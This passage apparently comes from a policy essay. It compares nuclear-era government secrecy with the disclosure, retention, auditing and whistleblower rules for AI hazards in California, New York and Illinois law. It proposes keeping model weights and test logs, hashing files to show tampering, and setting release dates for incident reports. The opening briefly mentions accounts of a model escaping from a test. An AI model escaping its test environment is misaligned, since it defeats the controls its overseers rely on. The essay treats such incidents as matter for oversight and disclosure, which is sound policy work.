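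The motives for withholding information also overlap. An account of how a model escaped from a test could help attackers, but it could also help a plaintiff or worry investors. Colonel Haywood's memorandum of 1947 gave lawsuits and public opinion as reasons for secrecy. The state laws do not allow redaction on those grounds. A redaction must be necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, and the developer must describe the redaction as far as those concerns permit. This improves on the practice of the AEC, which often kept outsiders from learning that a document existed. But the company decides what is necessary, and neither California nor New York requires an outside auditor to compare the redacted and full versions.

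The state laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. A developer that misled a questioner about such a risk, as Palfrey misled Pesonen about the reactor study in 1965, would now be taking a legal risk, but someone would have to find the hidden documents to prove the case.

Private ownership weakens the comparison, but its effect on openness is mixed. AI companies have competitors, customers and business partners who can report what happens to them, and outside researchers can test a model once it is on sale, whereas they could not buy a reactor to see how it failed. But the AEC's records survived its abolition because another agency inherited them. A company's records may be lost if it goes bankrupt, sells its assets or replaces its storage system, and no archive has a general right to collect them.

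AI also changes much faster than reactors did. Companies can withdraw or modify a faulty model within days, whereas the reactors that relied on emergency cooling stayed in place for decades. Prompt disclosure can therefore prevent more harm, but only while the model is in use. A report two years later may describe a model that nobody uses, though its successors could have the same fault if they were trained similarly.

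Keeping AI records for only a short time is unsafe, even though AI products are replaced quickly. In the nuclear cases, records were released between 8 and about 50 years after the event. If officials had destroyed every record after five years, none of the original documents would have survived until release. Under a ten-year rule, only the WASH-740 papers would have survived. AI incidents may come to light sooner, but a few public cases from one year are not enough to establish this.

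Evidence about AI hazards could be much better than it was for nuclear hazards. Hanford's analysts had to estimate its iodine releases indirectly, but a computer can record every command a model issues and when. A reviewer may therefore be able to read the sequence directly. However, the same computer can also erase that record automatically. OpenAI could report in August on warnings from before July only because some record of them remained.

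### Rules that would help later reviewers

Keeping a model would probably cost little. A model with two trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 4 terabytes. At an assumed $20 per terabyte a month, storing one copy for 25 years would cost about $24,000. The company would spend more on preserving the harness and on computers able to run the model. Security is a harder problem, because a thief who took the weights of a dangerous model could run it without the developer's safeguards. Keeping the copy offline, under the control of more than one person, would reduce that risk.

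Logs of conversations with the public contain medical, financial and personal details, so keeping all of them for decades would create a new hazard. Logs of a company's own safety tests and internal agents contain far fewer such details. A sensible rule would be to keep the test and internal logs for a long time and delete customer logs quickly unless they bear on an incident. The *New York Times* case shows that a court can also order companies to remove names and use a sample.

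Developers could make tampering easier to detect by giving an outside body a cryptographic hash of each file when they create it. A hash is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and changing even one character produces a different code. The outside body learns nothing about the contents, but can tell years later whether a file is the original. A hash cannot bring back a deleted file, but a dated list of hashes would at least provide evidence that something was missing, which ACHRE often lacked.

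Incident reports should also have a release date. New York legislators have considered a similar idea for other records. The Assembly passed a bill under which public-records exemptions for documents submitted to state agencies would expire after three years unless renewed, according to Citizen Portal's *Assembly limits FOIL exemptions to three‑year periods in bid to increase transparency* (2026), a software-written summary of a legislative session. A Senate bill that appears to match it would require submitters to prove they are entitled to an exemption. BillTrack50 (2026), a legislative tracking service, lists the Senate bill as sent to the Rules Committee in June. It is unclear whether either bill would override the RAISE Act's separate exemption for incident reports.

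Three years would be a reasonable initial period of secrecy for records of AI hazards. Companies will usually have repaired an exploited software flaw by then, but instructions for making a biological weapon would still be dangerous. Officials should therefore be able to renew the secrecy of particular passages if they state a reason. If developers put dangerous technical details in a separate annex when they write a report, officials could avoid the line-by-line reading that slowed DOE.

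Outside investigators can help before any release date. Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). In California, a version of SB 53 described by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee in July 2025 would have required audits from 2030. New York dropped an audit requirement from its final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

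The Illinois auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer pays the auditor but cannot make the fee depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. However, the developer may require the auditor to work on company premises and may forbid note-taking or copying. The developer then publishes the report with its own redactions, and even the attorney general may receive only a redacted copy. Because the auditor has access but is not free to publish, the audit falls short of full independent review. It also covers only whether the company complied with its disclosure and risk-management duties, not whether its models are safe.

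A ban on notes protects trade secrets but leaves auditors without their own record. The law could instead let auditors take notes and leave them in a sealed file that neither they nor the company could alter. A later inquiry could then see what the auditors had examined and whether the company's redactions had removed anything important.

Employees may know about a hazard before an auditor arrives. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bars developers from retaliating against covered employees who report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide a way to report anonymously within the company. This protection does not cover someone who gives a document to a newspaper or an independent scientist. New York's final law has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState. Illinois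 has stronger rules on internal reporting than the other two states, but it defines a covered employee as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who noticed a fault might not qualify.

Companies should also have to keep written objections, and the replies to them, for at least as long as they keep audit reports. This would cost very little, but staff who expect outsiders to read their messages may raise concerns by telephone instead, and managers may discourage them from writing anything down. A retention rule would therefore work better if it also required managers to record each serious objection and explain in writing why they accepted or rejected it.
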